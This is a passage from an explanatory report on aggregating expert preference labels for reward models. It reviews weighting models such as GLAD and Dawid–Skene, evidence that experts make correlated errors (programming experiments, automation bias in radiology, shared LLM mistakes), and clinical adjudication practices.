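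Since d_i is positive, it can make the verdict more or less certain but can't reverse it. Difficulty affects the winner only indirectly, by making an expert's mistakes on hard items count less against their ability. Difficulty matters more for soft labels, where the degree of certainty is part of the target.

The drawback is that GLAD has to estimate one more unknown per item, its difficulty. With 10,000 pairs and three votes on each, that means estimating 10,000 difficulties, along with every expert's ability, from 30,000 votes.

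In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GLAD scored 92.2% on products, 95.2% on tweets, 53.6% on documents and 36.5% on websites. It trailed Dawid–Skene on the first three and majority vote on documents. It took 15 minutes on the product data, compared with 1.5 seconds for Dawid–Skene. But across the 19 datasets of Li and colleagues, GLAD's average accuracy was almost the same as Dawid–Skene's, and its improvement over majority vote was more consistent (p = 0.03). *Knowledge Learning with Crowdsourcing*, a review from 2022, therefore seems too severe in calling GLAD's performance on real data unsatisfactory.

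GLAD does not protect against errors that experts share. In the model, an expert with positive ability always has at least a 50% chance of being right, however hard the item, so GLAD cannot represent an item that competent experts usually get wrong. If they unanimously choose the wrong dose, GLAD will tend to estimate that the question was easy.

### Learning a classifier and the reliabilities together

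Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, used the content of each item, which Dawid–Skene ignores. Their method trains a classifier to predict the true label while estimating each expert's error rates. It came from work on computer-aided diagnosis, where several radiologists may label the same image and a biopsy can show who was right.

The algorithm resembles the one for Dawid–Skene, but the classifier's prediction for the particular item replaces the overall share of each label. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that A is better, given the item's features x, then

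odds for A = p(x) / (1 − p(x)) × P(votes if A is better) / P(votes if B is better)

The method retrains the classifier on the resulting probabilities, updates the experts' error rates and repeats.

Suppose three physicians, each right 80% of the time, vote two to one for A. Their votes multiply the odds for A by 4. If the classifier rates A and B equally likely to be better, the probability that A is better is 0.80. If it has learned from many similar pairs that A has only a 10% chance, the probability falls to 0.31, and B becomes the label. The classifier's estimate acts as an extra vote, and it can correct the label when two physicians happen to make the same mistake.

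This requires features that predict the true label, and enough similar items for the classifier to learn from. Raykar and colleagues report that the method beat majority vote in their experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues say in their survey that such joint methods often outperform separate aggregation, possibly because they use the items' features, but take more computation to train. The large comparisons above don't test this claim, because they gave each method only the votes. The version of Raykar's method that Zheng and colleagues included was therefore Dawid–Skene with a prior and no classifier.

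The same mechanism can spread a shared mistake. Suppose A is the cautious answer and is better, but most physicians favour confident answers on this kind of question. The classifier learns this preference and gives A a 10% chance. When a panel includes two physicians who correctly choose A, the calculation is the same as before, and the classifier overturns their verdict.

### When weighting pays

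Weighting helps most when the experts are very unequal. On a panel of three, one expert with accuracy p should overrule two colleagues with accuracy c only if

p / (1 − p) > [c / (1 − c)]²

If the colleagues are right 65% of the time, an accuracy of 78% is enough for the expert to outweigh them. If they are right 80% of the time, the expert needs more than 94%, which is why weighting changed no winners in the earlier example with accuracies of 80% and 90%. On panels of five with the same accuracies, weighting changes the winner only when two stronger physicians oppose three weaker ones, and it raises the panel's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

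The developer also needs enough votes from each expert. Li and colleagues proposed weighting workers by a smoothed version of their inverse error rate, with a prior that acts like a number of imaginary items. Average accuracy rose steeply as the prior grew to about ten items and changed little beyond that. With a prior of 15 or 30 items, this was the only method in their study to beat majority vote at the strictest significance level, with a gain of about 1.5 points. They chose the prior's strength after seeing results on the same 19 datasets, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The result still supports using a prior when each physician has cast few votes.

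A single reliability score can also mislead if experts specialise. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example where Dawid–Skene does worse than majority vote because it gives most of the weight to workers who understand only one type of item.

An improvement in average accuracy can hide the damage. Suppose 90% of dosing questions concern adults and 10% concern children. One physician is right on 98% of the questions about adults but only 50% of those about children, while two colleagues are right on 75% of both. Given unlimited data, Dawid–Skene correctly estimates the first physician's overall accuracy at 93%, which is high enough for that physician to overrule both colleagues every time, including on questions about children.

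| | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Adult questions | 93% | 98% |
| Children's questions | 75% | 50% |
| All questions | 91% | 93% |

A benchmark would show a two-point improvement, although the error rate on children's questions has doubled. If the specialist's mistakes there follow a pattern, such as using adult doses, a reward model could learn it. The developer could estimate reliability separately for each specialty. *Modeling annotator expertise* goes further, using a joint model in which an annotator's accuracy varies with the item. Both approaches need votes from each expert on each kind of item.

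Dependence between the experts also limits the benefit. In the original simulation with seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene cut the error rate from 9% to 3%. If every annotator were wrong on a further blind spot covering 10% of all items, and Dawid–Skene performed as before on the rest, it would cut the error rate from 18.1% to 12.7%. But every blind-spot error would remain, and these would make up 79% of the wrong labels instead of 55%. Weighting would remove only scattered mistakes, which are the hardest for a policy to exploit.

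## Evidence that trained experts make the same mistakes

The blind spots in the previous sections were made up. To measure real ones, a researcher needs a task with known answers, many skilled people working separately, and enough cases to count how often they fail on the same case. Software engineers ran such an experiment in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. Like an expert panel, the method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

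Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to computer science students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students agreed to work alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

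Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. If program i fails with probability p_i, independently of the others, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P(no failures) = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_27)

Subtracting the probabilities of no failure and of exactly one failure from 1 gives the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input. At the measured failure rates, this should have happened on about 127 inputs in a million. It happened on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs.

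Voting still helped. According to figures the researchers published later, a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. Given the measured failure rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs that made a Virginia program fail. In a preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared at both universities. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers.

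Knight and Leveson blamed that error on a poor grasp of numerical analysis, but they also suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. In preference labeling, difficulty alone pushes experts toward guessing, which makes them wrong up to half the time, but a shared misconception can lead nearly all of them to the same wrong label.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students said that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming. They argued that its programmers had no required development standard to follow and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own study of six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

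In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the rival studies that published failure rates. They also said that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. The rival study had not tested independence statistically. A NASA-led project with 20 programs from four universities did test it and also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that reported this result.

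The Reply is more convincing than the critics on whether failures were independent, although it quotes them selectively. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still called fault correlation a debatable topic, and Lyu had been one of the critics.

It is less clear how far the result extends to experts. Twenty-one of the 27 programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, but the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

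### When experts see the same suggestion

A physician who asks a chatbot about a dose before voting may get the same wrong answer as the other two members of the panel. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly AI suggestions affect specialists by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

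The first two columns of figures below show how often the radiologists chose the right category. The last two are calculated for a panel of three, assuming that its members' answers differ only by independent chance once they have seen the suggestion.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | At least two of three correct, right suggestion | At least two of three correct, wrong suggestion |
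|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 89% | 10% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 91% | 15% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 92% | 43% |

Voting makes the panel more accurate when the suggestion is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

A tool that is rarely wrong can lead most of a panel to the same mistake without making their errors highly correlated overall. Suppose the suggestion is wrong on 5% of items and the inexperienced radiologists respond as in the table. The covariance of two radiologists' errors is then 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.797 − 0.198)² = 0.017. Dividing by the variance of one radiologist's errors, 0.179, gives a correlation of 0.10. But on the items where the suggestion is wrong, the majority would be right only one time in ten.

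Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, points out that the experiment used invented suggestions, a much higher error rate than clinical systems have, and readings with no consequences for patients. The comparison also combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, so it doesn't show how far accuracy falls below its unaided level.

A more recent experiment did include an unaided comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on healthy cases that the tool wrongly flagged, they gave the all-clear more often with the tool (39%) than without it (21%), so they didn't follow it blindly. For a panel, this suggests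 that a checking tool may be more dangerous when it overlooks a missing caution than when it raises a false alarm.

On brain scans, by contrast, an AI tool's false alarms appeared to sway inexperienced readers but not very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of scans unremarkable without AI and 23.3% when the tool raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. Each group gave only 30 ratings per condition, too few to establish that experts are immune to false alarms.

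#### Advice from language models

Physicians also follow wrong advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on the use and limits of AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

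The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group that received unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group that received some with errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, accuracy on the altered cases was about 62%. Because every participant had received the training, the trial shows that training didn't prevent the errors from lowering accuracy, but it can't show whether training reduced the effect.

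Shared suggestions can also make annotators agree more. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, access to the same AI tool raised agreement (kappa) from 0.506 to 0.611 among junior radiologists and from 0.538 to 0.611 among senior ones. Accuracy improved less, with the probability of rating a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case rising from 0.739 to 0.773.

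Suggestions can change the labels as well as the agreement rate. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 online workers assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, with five people labelling each quotation. Without suggestions, 8% of the tags that GPT-4 would have proposed were assigned by all five. When the screen highlighted those tags in advance, the figure rose to 38%.

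Workers marked the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of 200 quotations without help and in 19 when shown GPT-4's suggestions as text. The study had no answer key to show which count was closer to the truth, so the higher agreement is not evidence of greater accuracy. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test specialists, but they say specialists might resist the suggestions better.

### Different models with the same wrong answer

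Giving each expert a different language model would make their mistakes less similar only if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

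Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. Giving each expert a different leading model may therefore provide less protection against shared errors as the models improve.

Models can easily share more wrong answers than chance would predict, because some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline than random choice. For each pair of models, it estimates from all the other models how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. This separates the similarity of the two models from the general appeal of a wrong answer. Both can cause shared errors on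 an expert panel, since a tempting answer can mislead every expert even if their tools have nothing in common.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but weaker models outvoting a stronger one could also produce it. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

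### Shared habits and instructions

Experts may also share a preference for long, confident or familiar-sounding answers. The length figures in the first section came from general preference datasets, so they don't show whether physicians and lawyers prefer longer answers too. Knight and Leveson's programmers overlooked the same faults, but that isn't evidence that experts prefer the same style.

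A developer can use matched gold pairs to measure whether experts favor longer answers. One physician compares a short, correct answer with a long, wrong one. Another compares a padded version of the correct answer with a trimmed version of the wrong one, so the medical facts are the same but the correct answer is now the longer one. Suppose the panel is wrong on 25% of pairs when the wrong answer is longer and on 10% when it is shorter. With 100 pairs of each kind, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25. The same design can measure whether experts favor confident wording.

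Instructions can also give everyone the same bias. For example, a rubric that awards points for a disclaimer may lead the whole panel to reward unhelpful standard warnings. Knight and Leveson reduced this risk by using a specification that had been tested in an earlier experiment. They answered the programmers' questions by email, and when a question revealed a general flaw, they sent the correction to everyone. A pilot round would let a developer find similar flaws in a labelling guide.

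### Measuring joint errors on gold items

With gold items, a developer can count how often two experts are wrong on the same item. Let e_1 and e_2 be their error rates and J the share of items on which both are wrong. The correlation between their errors is

correlation = (J − e_1 × e_2) / square root of [e_1 × (1 − e_1) × e_2 × (1 − e_2)]

Suppose two physicians are each wrong on 20 of the same 100 gold items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four. If both are wrong on ten, the correlation between their errors is (0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.375.

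With 100 items, this estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.11, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.60. A panel of three with a correlation in that range between each pair would be equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.3 independent experts, by the effective-number formula from the earlier section. Increasing the gold set to 500 items would narrow the interval to about 0.28 to 0.47, but 500 items would cost around $9,000 to $21,000 per physician at Mercor's advertised rates and ten minutes per item.

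Accurate experts make fewer errors, so it is even harder to measure how often they make the same ones. If two experts are each wrong on ten of 100 items and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on one item on average, but there is about a 6% chance that they will both be wrong on three or more.

Differences in item difficulty also raise the correlation between physicians' errors. Suppose two physicians are each wrong on 5% of easy items and 35% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and their errors are independent within each group. The correlation across the whole set is still 0.14. A developer should therefore compare items of similar difficulty before concluding that two physicians share a blind spot.

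For a small panel, reading the items that panelists got wrong together may be more useful than calculating the correlation coefficient. If eight of the ten involve an omitted kidney adjustment, the developer knows what to investigate, even though the correlation is imprecise. This only works if the gold set contains such cases. In their Reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as programmers. Physicians who write gold items could likewise overlook the same things as the panelists.

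### Changing who judges and what they see

Recruiting from different institutions did little to reduce shared mistakes among the programmers in Virginia and California. A developer would probably do better to recruit people with different knowledge, such as a clinical pharmacist for questions about doses.

One expert without the blind spot may not change the majority. As in the earlier example with one unaffected expert, two physicians with a blind spot would outvote a pharmacist without it, and the developer would gain only a split vote to investigate. If the panel instead had one physician with the blind spot and two pharmacists who are each right 90% of the time, both pharmacists would have to be right for the majority to be right. That would happen on 81% of blind-spot items, assuming the pharmacists' errors are independent.

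Showing that a recruitment policy works would also require many gold items. If each expert is wrong on 20% of items, a developer needs roughly 500 gold items per pair of experts to detect a fall in the correlation between their errors from 0.4 to 0.2 with the usual 80% power.

#### Blind first judgments

Recording each vote before the expert sees a tool's or a colleague's answer is cheaper and better supported. When they worked alone, the ten mammography readers found far more of the cancers the tool missed. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Hiding the tool's answer but showing colleagues' votes would therefore solve only part of the problem.

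Banning tools altogether would also deprive experts of correct suggestions. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic cases, while physicians with conventional resources had a median of 74%. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, so access to the model did little to improve their judgment.

A developer could let each physician vote before seeing the tool's output and again afterward, and keep both votes. Comparing the two votes on gold items would show whether the tool corrects more errors than it introduces. The developer could also use the first votes to measure correlation without the tool's influence. This requires experts not to consult a chatbot before they first vote, which is difficult to enforce when they work from home.

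Warnings and explanations have less support. Dratsch suggests, according to the radiology society RSNA, that designers show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons and make them feel accountable for their decisions. Sánchez cautions that an explanation produced after the fact can increase trust without helping users recognise a wrong answer.

Varying the experts' tools should help most when the tools draw on different sources. Three chatbots may all repeat the same outdated dose, while a current prescribing database, a clinical guideline and a chatbot are less likely to share that error. No controlled comparison yet shows how much this would reduce the errors experts make in common.

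### Asking experts to predict their colleagues' votes

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the "surprisingly popular" method in 2017 as a way to find the correct answer when most of a group is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the method chooses "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know that tend to expect others to make the mistake, while people who think the capital is Philadelphia mostly expect others to agree with them.

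The method therefore needs some people who know the right answer and realise that others don't. It also assumes that people who think they have special knowledge are usually right. In the original tests, which included questions about state capitals, the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote.

Those tests used groups much larger than a panel of three, and with three experts the method can do much worse than majority vote. Suppose answer A is correct, 80% of physicians would choose it, and they predict on average that 75% will. In a large poll, A is surprisingly popular and wins. In a panel of three, A gets either all the votes or at most 67%, which is below the predicted 75%. The method therefore chooses the wrong answer whenever the panel isn't unanimous for A, which happens 49% of the time. Majority vote would be wrong only 10% of the time. Even with 100 physicians,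 the method would choose the wrong answer about 9% of the time in this example.

The method also can't overturn a unanimous mistake. If all three physicians choose the wrong dose, that answer has 100% of the votes, and no predicted share can be higher. A developer who suspects a shared mistake could apply the method to a hundred physicians, asking them one question about adjusting doses for kidney function, and check the result against current prescribing data. The developer could then use the answer to correct the labels on every pair that depends on that rule.

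## Adjudication by senior reviewers: evidence from clinical labelling

A vote records which answer an expert chose but not the reason. If one of three physicians noticed the patient's kidney value and the other two overlooked it, majority vote discards the observation that mattered. In adjudication, someone looks at the item again, so an expert with a good reason can prevail even when outnumbered. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from eye specialists grading photographs of the retina.

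### Who settles a dispute

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes two alternatives to a majority vote. In one, two or more experts judge the item independently, and a more senior expert settles any disagreement. In the other, at least three experts judge independently, then discuss their disagreements until they all agree.

Panels can save senior reviewers' time by using a third reader of the same rank as the first two, who sees only the items on which they differ. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* describes four pairs of ophthalmologists who worked this way. The final grade was the median of the two or three grades, which always lies within the range of the first two, so the third reader could not make the result more serious than both colleagues had reported.

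When preference labels have two options, calling in a third reader only when the first two disagree produces exactly the same labels as a majority vote of three, provided the third reader can't see the earlier votes. If the first two agree, a third vote can't change the result. This approach therefore only saves money. Two physicians from the blind-spot panel described earlier would disagree on 16.2% of items, so the developer would pay for an average of 2.16 judgments per item instead of three. To get better labels, the developer needs a more accurate reviewer or an exchange of reasons.

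### What discussion recovered

Specialists grade diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists independently grade 1,958 photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to use. The specialists then reviewed every photograph they had graded differently, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, until they agreed. They did the same for another 3,737 photographs that the researchers used to tune an algorithm.

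The table compares the consensus on the 1,813 photographs with the majority of the specialists' original grades.

| Consensus grade | Photographs | Majority gave the same grade | Majority was milder | Majority was more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

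After discussion, the specialists agreed that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Each specialist working alone had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of them. Their majority vote had identified 185, or 88.1%, and they identified the other 25 only through discussion.

Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, and 97 of those changes were towards more severe disease. The majority's mistakes were therefore mostly underestimates of severity, and a model trained on the majority labels would tend to underestimate it too.

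To find out what went wrong in ordinary voting, the researchers also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs. Their majority vote caught 83.8% of the moderate-or-worse cases. A retina specialist then examined the 193 disagreements between the majority grade and the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved marks that may have been artifacts rather than disease, and 16% were about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether a case is graded mild or moderate.

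Discussion probably helps in several ways. An expert who missed a microaneurysm can see it once a colleague points to it. Dust on a lens causes repeated mistakes because it leaves the same mark on many photographs, but a specialist who recognises this artifact can warn the others. The specialists also found the grading definitions ambiguous in places. Many of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions, which suggests that they had been applying different standards.

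### Why the consensus is only a reference

Krause and colleagues measured the majority vote against the specialists' own later opinion. They had no independent record of which eyes were diseased. Because the specialists reviewed only the photographs they had disagreed on, any case that all three missed stayed labelled as healthy in the reference.

If all three specialists missed a further 20 cases, the majority would have caught 185 of 230, or 80% instead of 88.1%. The 210 cases cannot include any that all three missed, which also makes the specialists' errors look independent, because those missed cases are the ones that would reveal a shared tendency to miss the same cases. Given the specialists' individual detection rates, a majority vote with independent errors would have caught 86.7% of the 210, close to the 88.1% observed.

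A majority of the ophthalmologists saw moderate or worse disease in 31 photographs that the three retina specialists graded by consensus as mild or healthy. The study counted these as mistakes by the ophthalmologists. Most of them may be, but some could be cases that all three specialists overlooked.

The study also used the adjudicated grades to tune and test the algorithm, but left training on them to future work. It shows that discussion changes labels in a consistent direction, but not how much a model would gain from training on the changed labels.

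### Discussion with a limit

Experts may take a long time to agree, so later studies limited the discussion. In *Deep Learning and Glaucoma Specialists*, Phene, Dunn and colleagues (2018) drew rotating panels of three from a pool of 12 specialists to judge 1,205 photographs for signs of glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. The three first graded each photograph independently. In a second round, they graded it again in random order and could see the earlier grades and comments, but not who had written them.

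After two rounds, only 594 photographs (49.3%) had full panel agreement on every feature of the optic nerve and on whether to refer the patient. For the rest, the researchers took the median of the second-round grades.

To check this shortcut, they compared both rounds with full adjudication on 100 photographs. The first-round median differed from full adjudication on nine grades and three referral decisions, and the second-round median differed on three grades and one referral decision. One exchange of grades and comments therefore produced most of the changes that a longer discussion would have made. All nine differing first-round grades were too mild, the same direction of error as in the retinopathy study. These counts are small, though, and the benchmark, full adjudication, was only a longer version of the same process.

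Specialists who took no part in setting the reference often disagreed with it. Phene and colleagues asked three other glaucoma specialists to grade 411 of the photographs, and these specialists flagged between 38% and 64% of the cases that the panels had marked for referral. The panels may have found signs through discussion that a lone specialist misses, or they may have settled on a lower threshold for referral. The second explanation is plausible because glaucoma has no single agreed set of guidelines for diagnosis from photographs.

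In a Thai screening study, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) had two retina specialists grade each selected photograph independently. The two then took turns revising their grades, with access to each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the photograph three times, a separate senior specialist decided the grade independently.

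### What a perfect ruling on split items leaves behind

These procedures mostly send disputed items to review. The earlier panel of three physicians with a 10% blind spot splits on 24.3% of all items, and the majority is wrong on a tenth of those. Reviewing the splits can therefore correct the majority label on at most about 2.4% of all items.

If a senior reviewer settled every split correctly, the overall error rate would fall from 12.5% to 10.1%, a reduction of only about a fifth. Almost all the remaining errors come from the blind spot, where the panel agrees on the wrong label. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the senior reviewer would have to settle 2,430 splits. At ten minutes each and the rates that Mercor advertises for physicians, these reviews would cost roughly $45,000 to $100,000 and correct about 243 labels.

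A less accurate senior reviewer could make the labels worse. In this model, the majority is right on 90% of the split items. If a reviewer who is right on only 85% of them can overrule the panel, the overall error rate rises from 12.5% to 13.7%. The developer should therefore measure the reviewer's accuracy on gold items that split the panel.

### Auditing unanimous verdicts

This panel is wrong more often when it is unanimous (13.3%) than when it is split, so a reviewer who doesn't share its blind spot would correct more errors by checking random unanimous items than by settling disputes.

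Suppose the developer moves 300 of the 2,430 reviews from split items to random unanimous ones. This leaves about 30 errors in the split items uncorrected, but the reviewer finds about 40 among the unanimous ones. Nearly all of these concern the same kind of item, such as a dose that ignores kidney function, so the developer can send all 1,000 or so such pairs to someone with the right knowledge. If the reviewer instead finds no errors among the unanimous items, the panel probably agreed because the items were easy, and the developer can return to reviewing split ones.

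In screening programmes, readers' judgments can be checked against outcomes that don't depend on a panel's opinion. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* followed 99,013 mammograms for two years and collected pathology reports on the women whom the readers called back. The first reader's recalls led to 616 cancers. A second reader, who couldn't see the first reader's decisions, recalled another 612 women, and 82 of them had cancer. So about 12% of the cancers found were among women whom the first reader had cleared. The second reader also produced more than six false alarms for each extra cancer, so a fresh look at undisputed items can add errors as well as take up the reviewer's time.

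For difficult skin lesions, too, researchers found the fewest misclassifications when every lesion received a second opinion and all reviewers were specialists in skin pathology. But *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* concluded that second opinions did not substantially reduce misclassification, and early melanomas remained hard to classify under every strategy.

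#### Which items to audit

Panels can agree mostly on one kind of answer. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists graded 670 eyes. Where they were unanimous, 98% of the final grades were "no retinopathy". Of the 36 patients with worse than mild disease, only two had no disagreement about severity. Auditing the unanimous verdicts would therefore mostly mean looking for missed disease. Before auditing a preference dataset, a developer could likewise check whether unanimous verdicts mostly favour short or confident answers.

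In the Thai study, specialists reviewed the photographs on which the local grader and an algorithm disagreed about disease that might need referral, as well as a random 5% of those on which the two agreed (1,250 photographs). The paper reports that the grader and the algorithm matched the specialists 96.3% of the time, but does not make clear which photographs this figure covers. If it refers to the random sample, several hundred of the agreed grades that nobody checked would also have been wrong.

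Hsu, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation*, used models to choose which labels to check. They split 70,000 glaucoma photographs into two halves, trained a model on each half, and used each model to predict the labels in the other half. A label was suspect if the model confidently predicted the opposite referral decision. A specialist re-read 1,277 suspect photographs without seeing the original labels or knowing why the photographs had been chosen, and agreed with the model rather than the original label more than 85% of the time.

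The method is therefore efficient at finding isolated mistakes, but it would probably miss an error that all the experts share. If every physician prefers the unadjusted dose, both halves of the dataset contain the same error, so each model learns it and its predictions match the wrong labels in the other half. The labels in this study also came from single graders, and a panel would remove some of their individual slips. A developer looking for shared mistakes still needs a random sample, plus items with features that experts have reason to distrust.

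### Rank, anchoring and habit

Adjudication can introduce its own errors. In a live discussion, junior physicians may defer to a senior colleague without being persuaded. Krause's specialists overruled their own majority 113 times, so they did not simply side with the larger group, but one of them may have had unusual influence. Specialist C's original grades matched the consensus with a weighted kappa of 0.91, the same as the majority vote, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the other two specialists. (Weighted kappa counts a large difference in grade more heavily than a small one.) These figures fit C being either the best grader or the most persuasive one. Comparing the specialists' original grades on gold items, where the correct grade is already known, could help show which.

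Phene and colleagues removed names from the grades and comments, which should limit deference to rank. They had no comparison group that could see the names, so their results don't show how much this helped. Even without names, an expert can still see a colleague's answer and may anchor on it.

Breast screening provides some evidence on anchoring. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites research in which readers who couldn't see a colleague's decision recalled more women and found more cancers than readers who could. Other studies it cites found that arbitration then reduced recalls with little loss of detected cancers. This supports collecting independent judgments first and resolving disputes afterwards. Some of the extra recalls are false alarms, so the evidence doesn't show that blinded readers are more accurate in every respect. *Optimising breast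 cancer screening reading* adds that there has been little research on blinding the second reader, and that the latest European guidance recommends blinding only for research studies.

If the senior reviewer sees a two-to-one vote before reading the answers, the ruling may partly repeat that vote. To reduce this risk, a developer can ask for the reviewer's own choice before showing the panel's reasons.

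A senior reviewer's personal habits may harm a reward model more than either deference or anchoring. Suppose a reviewer is right on 90% of the split items, the same as the majority, but is wrong whenever the correct answer carries a long caveat. The labels still contain 243 errors in 10,000 pairs, but the errors now all favour answers without caveats instead of being scattered as they were under majority vote. A policy can exploit that bias.

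The Thai specialists had a habit of this kind. They tended to report disease when a case was ambiguous, which is reasonable in a screening programme because a patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight. But most of the disputed photographs were ambiguous, so this preference influenced many of the reference labels.

Rotating senior reviewers reduces the effect of any one reviewer's habits. If a developer divides the disputes among four senior reviewers and one of them penalises caveats, the habit affects about a quarter of the rulings. Comparing the reviewers' rulings on similar items may also expose it. Rotation doesn't reduce the effect of a habit that all four learned in the same training.

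Written reasons help the developer check a ruling. If a reviewer writes "B omits the kidney adjustment", the developer can compare that claim with prescribing data, while "A is clearer" suggests a preference about style. The specialists in the Thai and glaucoma studies could leave comments for one another, but neither study separated the effect of the comments from the effect of seeing the grades.

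Revising guidelines can change labels that nobody disputed. While grading swelling near the centre of the retina, some of Krause's specialists counted fatty deposits up to two optic-disc widths from the centre, although the protocol specified one. The specialists agreed on one width and reassessed every photograph where the condition might be present. Ruling only on the disputes would have left the unanimous labels unchanged. In the dosing example, a developer could add a rule about kidney function to the guidelines and re-label every pair it applies to.

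### Another opinion, a fresh label or a final ruling

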